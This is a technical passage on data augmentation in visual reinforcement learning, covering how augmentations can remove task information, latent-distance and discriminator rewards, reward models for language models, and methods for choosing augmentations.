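Games have no instructions, but the recorded action can contradict the mirrored image in the same way. This matters more when the mirrored image could be mistaken for a real one. In StarPilot, the player's ship faces the wrong way in a mirrored image, so a network can recognise the image as mirrored and learn its actions separately. That takes extra training but loses no information. In BigFish, a mirrored image looks like an ordinary one with the fish on the other side, so the same image can be paired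 with opposite actions.

The BigFish scores reported by Laskin and colleagues don't rank the augmentations by how badly they conflict with the game. Judging by the game's rules, flips should do more harm than colour changes, but with 200 levels, flips lowered the score from 4.3 to 3.5, while colour jitter lowered it to 1.5.

Quarter and half turns did worse than flips in both games with 200 levels. They can also destroy more information in tasks with gravity, because once the image is turned upside down, a hanging pendulum looks much like an upright one. But a small tilt rotates the floor along with the body, so the network can still measure the angle between them.

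Kostrikov and colleagues tested much gentler versions when they chose the augmentation for DrQ. On the DeepMind Control Suite, they compared these alterations:

- shifts of up to four pixels
- cutout, applied to half of the images
- horizontal and vertical flips, each applied to a tenth of the images
- rotations of up to five degrees
- changes of brightness by at most 20 percent

They warned that flips and rotations can change the reward, but concluded that augmentation generally reduced overfitting and that random shifts were the most effective. Their comparison can't show which kinds of alteration are safe, because they flipped only one image in ten, a much weaker intervention than flipping half of them, as RAD does. It also covers only simulated bodies filmed by a well-placed camera. For Atari games, they turned every frame gray before the agent saw it and trained with shifts and brightness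 changes.

### The position of the target

Random shifts preserve the distance between a robot's hand and its target, but an augmentation that moved only the target would change it. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both moving the target and recolouring on seven simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Their robot learned from demonstrations and had two cameras, one on its wrist and one with an outside view. The team replayed recorded states in the simulator and altered what each camera showed, without changing the recorded actions.

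First, they recoloured the target in half of the altered demonstrations. Some policies saw the same recolouring in both cameras, and others saw one chosen independently for each camera. The independent recolourings did no measurable harm. Average success was 1.85 percentage points higher with them, with a 90 percent interval from 0.69 points lower to 4.63 points higher. Two of the tasks ask for a "black bowl", but each policy learned only one task, so it never had to use the word "black" to choose between objects.

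Next, the team displaced the target in the images by 10 centimetres, while the recorded actions still led to its true position. Policies trained with the same displacement in both cameras had a success rate about 4.3 points lower than policies trained with the true position. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two groups came from different batches of training. Displacing the target in different directions in the two cameras lowered the success rate by another 3.3 points (90 percent interval 0.6 to 6.3), and batch differences don't affect this comparison.

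These losses are small compared with how much the policies relied on position. Success fell by 33 points when Jiang and colleagues trained policies with correct positions and displaced the target in the wrist camera only during the test. Training on false positions probably did so little damage because each training set contained an unaltered copy of every demonstration alongside four altered ones, so the policies still saw where the target really was. A false augmentation may therefore do limited harm if enough true images remain.

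Position in the frame can also carry information. In five of the Procgen games that Ko and Ok used, the camera follows the player, keeping it at the centre. They didn't use cropping in these games because it could make the player hard to find. In games that show the whole map, the player can be anywhere, so the network has to recognise it by its appearance whether or not the frame is cropped.

### Small objects

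Cutout and cropping can hide an object completely, especially a small one. The sample code for RAD covers a rectangle between 4 and 24 pixels on each side, and Procgen images are 64 pixels wide, so a patch of average size covers about 5 percent of the image. A small fish would therefore be hidden in roughly one altered image in twenty, which suggests that cutout should rarely remove information the agent needs.

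Ko and Ok found that coloured patches, implemented following Laskin and colleagues, severely reduced scores on BigFish. On the training levels, PPO scored 13.9 without augmentation, 5.2 with RAD and 2.5 with DrAC. Missing information can hardly explain such a large drop. The patches may resemble fish, forcing the agent to learn to tell real objects from false ones, but Ko and Ok didn't test this.

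Cropping removes pixels from the edges of an image, which matters if the task uses the whole image. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with such a task. The agent sees a photograph cut into a three-by-three grid of tiles, with one tile missing, and has to slide the others into place. If the agent uses cropping, the benchmark draws images at 100 by 100 pixels, so each tile is about 33 pixels wide. A crop to 84 pixels can cut off nearly half of every tile along one edge.

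The team settled on a different augmentation, which turns an image gray with a probability of 20 percent and then randomly shuffles its red, green and blue channels. They chose it after testing RAD, CURL and a third method with several augmentations, on puzzles made from five photographs, and measuring how many steps each agent needed. All three methods needed the fewest steps when grayscale and channel shuffling were combined.

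De Oliveira and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combination simplifies the image while preserving its structure, and prevents the agent from memorising particular colours. This makes sense for the task, because the solution depends on where each tile is. Exchanging the channels recolours all the tiles together and doesn't make one arrangement look like another. However, in the search the team measured only how fast the agent learned on familiar photographs, and they left the effect on generalization for later work.

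### Harder learning without lost information

If an augmentation lowered scores only by removing information, then the moment at which it enters training should make little difference. Ko and Ok varied that moment. They trained an agent with PPO, froze a copy of it, and then trained the network to imitate the copy on both original and altered images:

L = KL[π_old(a | s) ‖ π(a | s)] + KL[π_old(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s, ν))]

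Here π_old is the frozen copy and f(s, ν) is the altered image. The first term preserves the agent's behaviour on ordinary images, and the second extends that behaviour to altered ones. The full loss also compares estimates of V, but Ko and Ok found this unnecessary after training. Their InDA schedule alternates phases of imitation with PPO throughout training. Their ExDA schedule runs PPO alone for 20 million steps, then imitation with data from only half a million more steps.

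The most instructive results come from the game Heist, with random convolution as the augmentation. All the agents trained with a single background, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Training levels | Same levels, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without augmentation | 9.00 | 5.18 |
| RAD | 7.94 | 4.78 |
| DrAC | 5.95 | 5.47 |
| InDA | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| ExDA | 8.72 | 8.15 |

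Recolouring doesn't remove anything an agent needs to play Heist. ExDA used recolouring, kept nearly all of plain PPO's score on the training levels and did far better than PPO with new backgrounds. An agent can therefore play well and tolerate changes of colour. InDA used the same recolouring but scored over 40 percent lower than PPO on the training levels, because its agent couldn't learn to do both at once in the time available.

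Colour matters in Heist, where the player opens coloured locks with keys of the same colour. Recolouring the whole image usually leaves each key matching its lock, so the agent can still pair them. Similarly, a random shift preserves distances within a scene.

Ko and Ok argue that augmentation makes training harder much as real visual variety does. When they trained agents on Heist with more backgrounds, the gap between PPO and InDA narrowed. PPO trained with 15 backgrounds scored 6.53 on them. An agent that trained with one background and then learned from recoloured images scored 8.15 on the same 15, most of which it had never seen.

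The choice of algorithm can matter more than the timing. In the game Plunder, Ko and Ok used an augmentation that keeps a random rectangle of the image and blacks out the rest. On the training levels, PPO without augmentation scored 7.18, RAD scored 0, and DrAC scored 10.73. In Chaser, they combined this cropping with random recolouring. DrAC scored 0.16 and InDA 5.69, against 5.63 for PPO without augmentation. Chaser is another of the games that Ko and Ok had set aside because colour carries meaning there. In both games, one method failed almost completely while another, using the same augmentations, matched or beat the unaugmented agent, so the failure can't have come from missing information in the images.

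How much an augmentation helps also depends on what is new in the test. The next table shows average scores over several games, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1. Ko and Ok used seven games for random convolution and six for cropping, and two of the games were in both groups.

| Augmentation and method | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution, InDA | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
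| Random convolution, ExDA | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Crop, InDA | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Crop, ExDA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Recolouring nearly doubled the score on new backgrounds but reduced it on new levels, while cropping did the reverse. This fits the CoinRun results, where the test changed the themes. It also means a single test score isn't enough to tell whether an augmentation suits a task.

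Delaying augmentation until late in training doesn't always help. In Chaser, cropping speeds up learning, and the best schedule used it from start to finish. In Heist, the agent trained with cropping for the first 5 million steps, but it soon lost the gains after cropping stopped, and its score on new levels stopped improving. A designer who drops an augmentation partway through training therefore can't assume that the agent will keep ignoring what the augmentation varied.

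### Experiments that separate the two causes

Adding the augmentation after training, as in ExDA, tests whether the altered images still contain what the agent needs. The agent's score on ordinary images is not enough to show this, as Ko and Ok demonstrated with an augmentation that replaces every image with a black one. After ExDA, the agent still scored 8.6 on ordinary images in Heist, against 9.2 before, because the first term of the loss preserves its behaviour on those images regardless of how it behaves on altered ones.

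The test therefore has to use altered images too. Suppose a trained agent picks up red keys and skips blue ones, and the designer then adds an augmentation that gives every key a random colour. On ordinary keys, the agent can keep earning 0.7 points per key. On recoloured keys, it can no longer tell which were red. Since 70 percent were red, the loss is lowest if the agent picks up each key with a probability of 0.7, which earns only 0.28 points per key. Such a gap between ordinary and altered images suggests that the augmentation removed information the task needs. If the agent does well on both but had failed when the augmentation was present from the start, it more likely failed because the augmentation made learning harder. ExDA's score of 8.15 in Heist with new backgrounds comes from a similar test, although those backgrounds were natural variations rather than random recolourings.

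A researcher can test the trained encoder directly with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read one variable, such as the colour of a key, from the latent vector while the encoder stays frozen. If the probe fails on this encoder but succeeds on one trained without the augmentation, the augmentation has probably removed the variable or made it hard to read.

De Oliveira and colleagues used a probe to test whether the encoder kept the positions of the tiles in their puzzles. With five photographs, the probe was right 97.6 percent of the time for plain SAC and 98.7 percent for SAC with RAD. Grayscale and channel shuffling had therefore not removed the information the encoder needed, and the agent with RAD learned in less than half as many steps as the one without it.

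With ten photographs, the probe was right 89.7 percent of the time for RAD and 89.5 percent for CURL, which used the same augmentation. But CURL needed 5.24 million steps to reach 80 percent success, while RAD needed 0.82 million. A probe can therefore read task information equally well from two trained encoders even when one agent took six times as long to learn. Across all the agents in the study, though, those with more accurate probes tended to learn faster, so slow learning is still a reason to check for lost information.

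A successful probe doesn't prove that the agent uses the information the encoder kept. The arm with the red and blue balls may have encoded their colours but ignored them in the layers that determine its movements. Testing the agent on grayscale images, as Watanabe and colleagues did, shows whether its behaviour depends on colour, and a probe would show where that dependence was lost. Laskin and colleagues ran neither a probe nor a late augmentation on BigFish, so it's still unclear why color jitter did so much harm there.

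## What happens when the reward is measured in the augmented latent space?

The harm from color jitter in BigFish was easy to notice because the score fell. The game computed that score by its own rules, without the agent's encoder, so information the encoder lost could not affect how the score was measured.

Some agents have no such score. A designer who wants a robot to tidy a table may have no program that recognises a tidy table, but can easily photograph one. The robot can then learn from a *latent-distance reward*, which rises as the encoded camera image gets closer to the encoded photograph. If an augmentation merges two states that the robot must tell apart to do the task, both states also earn the same reward.

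### The red block and the blue block

Suppose a camera looks down on a tray, and the goal photograph shows a red block in the tray. A blue block of the same shape is also within the robot's reach. The designer rotated the hues of the training images at random, and the encoder gives a red block and a blue block the same latent vector. The robot loses one point per step until the distance between the encoded camera image and the encoded goal is zero. The robot needs 20 steps to fetch the red block and 12 to fetch the blue one.

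The robot scores −20 with the red block and −12 with the blue one, so it learns to fetch the blue one. Further training only makes it do so more reliably. The designer sees the return climb to −12 and level off, as it would if the robot had learned the right task.

Now suppose a colour sensor in the tray replaces the latent distance. Each attempt lasts 50 steps, and the robot can't take a block out of the tray again. Fetching the blue block now scores −50. If the red block always lies in the same place, a robot whose encoder merges the colours can still learn to go there, because this reward favours any cue that leads to the red block.

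If the blocks swap places at random, that robot can't tell which is which. Its best policy is to take the nearer one, which is red half the time, so its average return is (−12 − 50)/2 = −31. A robot that sees colour averages (−12 − 20)/2 = −16. The designer can find this 15-point loss by training a second agent without the hue rotation.

With the latent-distance reward, the agent trained with hue rotation takes the nearer block and scores −12 every time, while the agent trained without it fetches the red block and averages −16. A designer who chose augmentations by their return would therefore choose hue rotation, even though it makes the robot fetch the wrong block. Giving the policy a separate encoder that sees colour wouldn't help, because the reward would still be the same for both blocks.

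Real encoders rarely merge two states completely, but the robot can prefer the wrong block even when some distance remains. Suppose the penalty at each step is the current latent distance, which is 1 until a block reaches the tray, then 0 for the red block or d for the blue one. Over 50 steps, the total penalty is 20 for the red block and 12 + 38d for the blue one, so the robot prefers blue whenever d is below about 0.21. If attempts last 500 steps, d has to be below about 0.016, because the remaining distance is penalized for many more steps. Longer attempts lose this advantage if they end as soon as the distance falls below a threshold that is larger than d.

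### A reward made only of distance

Nothing outside the encoder checks the reward in RIG, a method that Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, developed for robots that have to reach whatever goal image a user supplies. It works as follows:

1. The robot moves at random, and the program collects images.
2. The program trains a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) on them. This is an encoder paired with a decoder that reconstructs the image, and its loss also limits how much information the latent vector carries.
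3. The program draws random points from the latent space and uses them as imagined goals.
4. The robot tries to reach each goal. After every step it receives the reward r = −‖e(s′) − z_g‖, where e is the encoder, s′ the new image and z_g the goal's latent vector.
5. After training, the user supplies a photograph, and the program encodes it as the goal.

The encoder can compute a reward for any image and any goal, so the program can also reuse old experience. For half of the records it draws from the replay buffer, it replaces the original goal with a newly imagined one and recomputes the reward. This makes learning much more efficient, but each of these rewards also depends on the encoder.

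If RIG's encoder merged red and blue blocks, practice couldn't reveal it, because the imagined goals come from the same latent space and couldn't specify red rather than blue. The user would find out only by giving the robot a photograph of a red block as its goal and watching what it did. The return is also hard to compare over time, because Nair and colleagues keep training the encoder as the robot reaches new states, which changes the reward for images the robot has already seen.

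RIG's encoder learns by reconstructing images instead of comparing altered copies, so what it drops depends on how much each detail contributes to the reconstruction error. A block 6 pixels wide covers only about 0.5 percent of an 84-by-84 image, so a VAE under strong pressure to compress might leave it out, however important it is to the user. With augmentation, the designer can deliberately choose some of what the encoder ignores.

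The training losses also leave the distances between unmerged states largely undetermined, which is another problem with such a reward. Nair and colleagues found that rewards based on distances in the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's limit on information, often led to no meaningful behaviour.

### Distance to a demonstration, with an outside check

A latent distance is less risky when it only helps the robot find a separate reward. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way. The robot arm receives a large reward for completing a task and a penalty for every other step. It would rarely complete the task by chance, so it is also rewarded for reaching states that resemble those in a few successful demonstrations.

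The resemblance is what the paper calls an augmentation-invariant distance:

d(f(o₁), f(o₂)) = ‖E(f(o₁)) − E(f(o₂))‖

Here o₁ and o₂ are two camera observations, f is a random augmentation and E is an encoder that produces 16 numbers. The encoder belongs to a VAE that also learns to predict the next latent vector from the current one and the robot's action.

An observation counts as a match if its distance to the nearest demonstration image is at most ε, the average distance between consecutive demonstration images, so the threshold is about one step of movement. The program recalculates ε as the encoder changes, so the arbitrary scale of the latent space doesn't affect which observations match, although distortions of its shape still could.

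If the nearest image is number t in a demonstration of length T, a match that doesn't complete the task earns

r′ = r + α^(T−t) · rₑ

The ordinary reward is r, the bonus rₑ is 1 and α is 0.98. Without a match, the robot receives only r. On the real robot, r is −1 for an ordinary step and 100 for success. A match with an image ten steps before the end of a demonstration therefore earns −1 + 0.98¹⁰, or about −0.18, and a match with the last image earns 0.

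These numbers matter if the encoder merges states. If it confused the red block with the blue one, the robot could put the blue block in the tray, match the final demonstration image and receive 0 per step, but it would never receive the 100 points for success. The false match could waste a lot of training time, but the designer would see a low success rate. In two of the real robot's tasks, success depends on colour. One counts as solved when more than 25 percent of the gripper camera's pixels are blue, and the other when more than 65 percent of the pixels in the lower half of its image are red.

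Zhao and colleagues used only one augmentation, a random crop from 128 by 128 pixels to 112 by 112. The decoder has to reconstruct the *uncropped* image, so the latent vector must encode each object's position in the full frame but not the position of the crop. The encoder can infer the full-frame position when the crop contains enough scenery to show where it was cut. Cropping is therefore safer for precise work with this target than with a loss that only pulls the representations of two cropped copies together.

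There is no direct evidence that the cropping improved the distance. The team started from RAD with demonstrations and added its own components one at a time, but never removed the augmentation. The new reward mattered most in the hardest simulated task, moving a drink can from one bin to another. On the real arm, the full method reached 100 percent success on three tasks within about two and a half hours of training each.

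The paper's one test of the distance itself used no augmentation. Zhao and colleagues placed a dot at three positions in a U-shaped maze, so that one pair was close together and another far apart.

| Distance measured in | Near pair | Far pair | Near divided by far |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.98 |
| Latent space of a plain VAE | 0.180 | 0.015 | 11.76 |
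| Latent space of the new method | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.48 |

The plain VAE, the kind of encoder RIG uses, put the far pair almost twelve times closer together than the near pair. Learning to predict the next state corrected the order, but the ratio between the two distances was still nearly twice the true one. Three positions in one maze are too few to show how often either result would recur.

*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes SGI, a method that trains an encoder on recorded Atari play before the agent receives any game scores. One of its three losses trains the encoder on a goal-reaching task. SGI augments the images, uses encoded states with added noise as goals, and computes a reward from distance in the latent space. The second loss trains the network to predict its own future latent vectors, and the third trains it to infer the action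 taken between two states.

After pretraining, SGI adapts the encoder to each game using 100,000 steps of play with the real score. If the augmentations had merged states with different consequences in the game, the game score could reveal it, but the goal-reaching exercise wouldn't. The exercise also seems to contribute little. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* that SGI needs the action loss to keep the encoder from giving every state the same vector, whereas the goal loss improves later play only slightly.

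### One crop or two?

Any method that compares a camera image with a goal image can shift the two images together or separately, a choice that doesn't arise for RAD or DrQ. This choice affects how precisely the robot can position things.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* trains one encoder, φ, for a state and action and another, ψ, for a future state. The loss moves φ(s, a) closer to the vectors of states that followed and away from those of random states. To reach a goal g, the policy chooses the action whose vector φ(s, a) is closest to ψ(g). This closeness acts as a value rather than a reward, since it reflects how likely an action is to lead to the goal. The method solved image-based tasks without augmentation.

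Merging two states would mislead this agent in the same way as the robot with the blocks. If ψ gave the same vector to a tray with a red block and a tray with a blue block, φ(s, a) would reflect the chance of reaching either one, and the policy would take the agent to whichever was easier to reach.

Suppose a designer adds DrQ's shifts of up to four pixels. A block is at column 40 in the camera image and column 44 in the goal image, so it has to move four pixels to the right. If the program shifts both images by the same amount, the gap stays at four pixels. If it shifts them independently, the apparent gap can be anything from 12 pixels to the right to 4 pixels to the left, so the goal sometimes appears to be on the wrong side of the block.

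The encoders could still locate the block if both images showed fixed scenery, but not if they showed only a plain surface around it. If one pixel covers 5 millimetres of that surface, an encoder that ignored these shifts completely would give the same encoding to positions 4 centimetres apart, and to more distant ones through chains of overlapping images. That would ruin a task such as putting a peg in a hole.

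A common shift doesn't require either encoder to discard position. Suppose φ represents the block's position x as (cos x, sin x), and ψ represents the goal position y as (cos y, sin y), with the units chosen so that the frame covers less than half a turn. Their inner product is

cos x cos y + sin x sin y = cos(x − y)

Shifting both images by u changes both vectors, so neither encoder is invariant, but the inner product stays the same because (x + u) − (y + u) = x − y. It is highest when the block is exactly at the goal. With independent shifts u and v, the inner product becomes cos(x − y + u − v), which varies with the shifts. On a plain surface, a loss that requires the same result for all independent shifts could be satisfied only if the comparison did not depend on position at all.

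Whether to shift the goal photograph and the current image independently depends on the camera. If the camera might move between taking the photograph and doing the task, independent shifts imitate a change the robot should ignore, and the robot needs the scenery to work out where things are. If the camera is bolted in place, a difference in position between the two images is what the robot has to correct.

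### When the reward ignores too little

The opposite failure occurs when a reward depends on differences that have nothing to do with the task. It is common in *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), where a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish images of an expert's behaviour from images of the agent's. The agent receives

R(s) = −log(1 − D(s))

where D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image s came from the expert. An image that could have come from either earns about 0.69, while one that the discriminator confidently attributes to the agent, with D = 0.05, earns about 0.05.

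At first, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert because the expert is more skilled. As the agent improves, the discriminator relies more on other differences, such as the lighting or the position of an unused object. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) shows that a good agent can then earn little reward because of features it doesn't control.

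They collected 100 human demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a red block. GAIL could learn this task, but it failed when they added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations, and it attributed 25 new human demonstrations to the agent. In another experiment, they started the agent's training attempts from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the agent, and GAIL did much better.

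The remedy, called TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. The designer assembles two *constraining sets*, one of expert images and one of agent images, that should differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each attempt, when neither the human nor the agent has done much yet. The discriminator maximizes

G(expert, agent) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(expert set, agent set)

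G is GAIL's usual objective, which increases as the discriminator gets better at separating two groups of images. The bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the images in the constraining sets correctly, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator can tell the early frames apart, the second term trains it to stop distinguishing them.

All the discriminators also learned from images augmented with random crops, rotations, noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. If there were several cameras, the program sometimes left some out. The table shows what happened without these augmentations, in approximate scores out of 200. The GAIL agent here includes a further improvement, also used in TRAIL, that ends attempts early once they appear to be succeeding.

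| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | GAIL | 165 | 115 |
| Lift the red block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | GAIL | 30 | 5 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation alone brought the score to 30 and the constraining sets alone to 10, but together they reached 180. Żołna and colleagues argue that generic augmentation can't solve the problem in general, because a network can't tell from the data alone which of two equally predictive features matters, so someone has to supply that information.

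The usual augmentations don't solve the problem of the extra blocks, because changing an image's brightness or cropping it leaves the blocks in the same arrangement. The discriminator also can't ignore all block positions, because it has to detect whether the red block has been lifted. An augmentation that moved only the blue and green blocks would express the right invariance, but the designer would have to know in advance that those blocks were the problem. With the constraining sets, the designer only has to judge that nothing relevant happens in the early frames.

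That judgement can be wrong too. TRAIL worked well with 1 to 20 early frames, but its results gradually worsened with more. Presumably the later frames began to show the task itself, so the discriminator learned to ignore part of what it was supposed to reward.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to avoid the need for such examples. They add a penalty that favours features whose link to expert behaviour stays the same across demonstrations from different settings. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average return rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrator's 4,304. The method needs data in which the irrelevant features vary between settings, so it also depends on the choice of demonstrations.

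A designer who sees only the learned reward will notice one of these failures more easily than the other. An encoder that merges too much gives a high reward for the wrong outcome, so nothing seems amiss. When a discriminator picks up irrelevant details, the reward is low even for the right outcome. This prompts the designer to investigate, but they can't tell from the reward alone whether the agent or the discriminator is at fault.

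### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward can also come from people's judgements. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches pairs of short clips and says which is better, and a network learns a reward that agrees with the answers. It predicts the probability that clip A beats clip B as

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the summed rewards of the two clips.

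Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, add an augmentation to this process. They assume that the important parts of an image are the ones that move, so they blur the pixels that haven't changed since the previous frame. An extra loss penalizes the reward network for giving the blurred and original images different rewards:

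L = L_preference + 0.6 · L_invariance

The method learned faster and finished with higher scores than its baseline on all three tasks tested, which were driving a car up a hill, walking on four legs and sweeping a puck into a goal. In place of a person, a program answered the comparisons using each task's true reward. (The paper's printed formula blurs the pixels that *have* changed, contrary to its own description. Implemented literally, it would train the reward network to ignore detail in the moving parts.)

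Movement is only a rough guide to importance. The puck's target never moves, so the method blurs it in every frame, while a passing shadow stays sharp. A mild blur probably does little harm, because the target remains visible as a patch of colour, but a stronger blur could erase a small target.

The comparisons contain information that didn't come from the encoder, unlike a latent distance. Suppose a person always prefers the red block in the tray to the blue one, but hue rotation has made the reward network give both the same reward. The network then predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair of clips that differ only in the block's colour, and its loss on those pairs can't fall below log 2 (about 0.69). A designer can see this in the results if the data include such pairs. If no one compares a red block with a blue one, the failure is as hard to detect as it is in RIG.

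### Separate examples for what matters and what doesn't

Reward networks for language models face both problems. They often give high scores to long or flattering answers, a fault similar to that of GAIL's discriminator. But a network trained to ignore too much would miss factual errors. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes a method called Crome, which uses separate augmentations for the two problems.

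To teach sensitivity, a language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one wanted quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward network learns to prefer the better version. To teach indifference, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which trains the network towards a preference of 0.5. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the preference. The designer doesn't have to list the unwanted features. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward networks, by up to 5.4 percent, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2 percent.

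Later methods rely less on augmentation. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Crome doesn't measure how well an answer fulfils the request. Its method estimates this by trying to reconstruct the request from the answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the network's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them.

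The same two kinds of examples can be used with images. RAD, DrQ and the other methods in this field mostly specify which changes to an image should make no difference, but the designer of a latent-distance reward could also specify which changes must make a difference. Two pictures of the red block in the tray under different lamps should have a distance near zero, while pictures of a red and a blue block there should be at least some minimum distance apart. Hue rotation would violate the second requirement, and the conflict would show up in the training loss even without an outside reward. This approach protects only the differences the designer thinks to include, and someone has to produce the paired images with a simulator or an image editor.

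Crome's ties also depend on the question, since the same two answers can be equal for one question and very different for another. Image goals need the same flexibility. A block's colour is irrelevant if the goal is an open drawer, but it matters if the goal is a red block in the tray. RIG encodes each image without reference to the goal, so an augmentation that merges red and blue does so for both goals. A reward network that receives the camera image and the goal together could ignore colour when the goal is the open drawer and respond to it when the goal is the red block.

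## How can designers choose augmentations without removing too much?

Specifying image pairs that must remain distinguishable protects only the differences the designer thinks to list. To rely less on the designer's foresight, some researchers have used the agent's score, the critic's gradients or the environment's rewards to work out what the encoder can ignore. Others keep the information in the encoder and let later parts of the system use it selectively.

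### Copying the faults of a real sensor

The designer sometimes knows exactly what will vary. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, but its readings are noisy and some pixels have no reading. A simulator produces perfect depth images, so someone who trains a walking robot in simulation can add noise and missing pixels as often as they occur with the real camera. These changes affect only the image and not the ground, so the recorded reward is still correct for the recorded action.

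Holes in the simulated camera images might hide the edge of a step, but at realistic rates they remove only information the robot would also lack outside the simulator, and it can learn to fill the gap from earlier frames. Exaggerating the faults is worse. If the real camera loses the edge in 5 percent of frames and the designer removes it in 50 percent, the robot may learn to shuffle even when it can see the edge clearly.

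Watanabe and colleagues relied on similar knowledge of the task when they kept the hue fixed for the arm with the red and blue balls. Choosing augmentations by hand takes no extra computation, but it covers only the variation that someone has seen or anticipated.

### Searching for the augmentation with the highest score

In the paper that introduced DrAC and its two penalties, Raileanu and colleagues also automated the choice of augmentation. They treat it as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Eight augmentations take the place of the machines. Before update number t, the program picks the augmentation f with the highest value of

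R̄ₜ(f) + c √(log t / Nₜ(f))

R̄ₜ(f) is the average return the agent earned after recent updates with f, and Nₜ(f) is the number of times the program has picked f so far. The second term is a bonus for augmentations the program has rarely tried, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose t is 100 and c is 0.1. The program has picked cropping 50 times, with an average return of 5.00, and color jitter 5 times, with an average of 4.95. With the bonus, cropping scores 5.03 and color jitter scores 5.05, so the program tries color jitter again. The averages include only recent returns because older ones come from a weaker agent.

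The table compares this search with simpler rules on the 16 Procgen games. Scores are percentages of plain PPO's, averaged over ten seeds.

| How DrAC's augmentation was chosen | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit search | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| Best single augmentation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| Crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| At random before each update | 99.5 | 103.4 |

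The search did as well as the best fixed choice without a separate training run for every augmentation. Its lead over cropping everywhere is about 7 points, less than the spread between runs, so a designer who always crops may lose little on these games. Random switching lost nearly all the benefit. Two more elaborate methods also scored lower: training a network to select an augmentation reached only 105.3 percent, and training one to generate an augmentation reached only 101.2 percent.

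A game's appearance is a poor guide to which augmentation will work best. Raileanu and colleagues note that Ninja resembles Jumper, yet color jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. They also tested whether the trained policies ignore the background by comparing each policy's action probabilities for the same scene with two different backgrounds. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities, was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for DrAC with the search.

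The search relies only on returns from the training levels, which can be misleading. A bandit would have scored the recolouring that Ko and Ok used throughout training as a pure loss, because its large gains came only on new backgrounds.

### Estimating which pixels matter

Recolouring the whole image changes both the key and the wall behind it. Task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA) is meant to change only the wall. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If darkening the key by 0.1 moves the agent's output by 0.5, the ratio is 5, while the same change to the wall might give a ratio of 0.1. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes TLDA as treating pixels with large constants as relevant to the task and augmenting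 the others.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar estimate for a different purpose. Their method, SCPL, computes the gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to every pixel, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and blanks out the rest. The critic then has to give the masked image ŝ the same value as the full one:

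L = (Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a))²

SCPL applies this loss to both original and altered images. The mask trains the critic to make its estimate using only the pixels that already affect it most, but doesn't limit what the augmentation changes. Like SVEA, SCPL also trains the critic on altered images. In addition, it predicts the next latent vector and the reward, and penalizes the policy for acting differently on altered images.

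Sun and colleagues tested agents on five control tasks with unfamiliar videos playing in the background. SCPL averaged 853 points, against 467 for SVEA and 747 for SGQN, an earlier method with saliency masks. Adding only the critic's losses to SAC raised the average from 145 to 733. Since SVEA already trains its critic on altered images, much of the gap between 467 and 733 probably comes from the masks. In a driving simulator with new weather, SCPL's car went 69 percent further without a collision than the next best method's.

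Gradients show what the critic currently uses, which isn't always what the task requires. Early in training, a critic may not yet have learned to associate a key's colour with reward. The gradient for the key is then small, so TLDA recolours the key, which makes the association harder to learn and can keep the gradient small.

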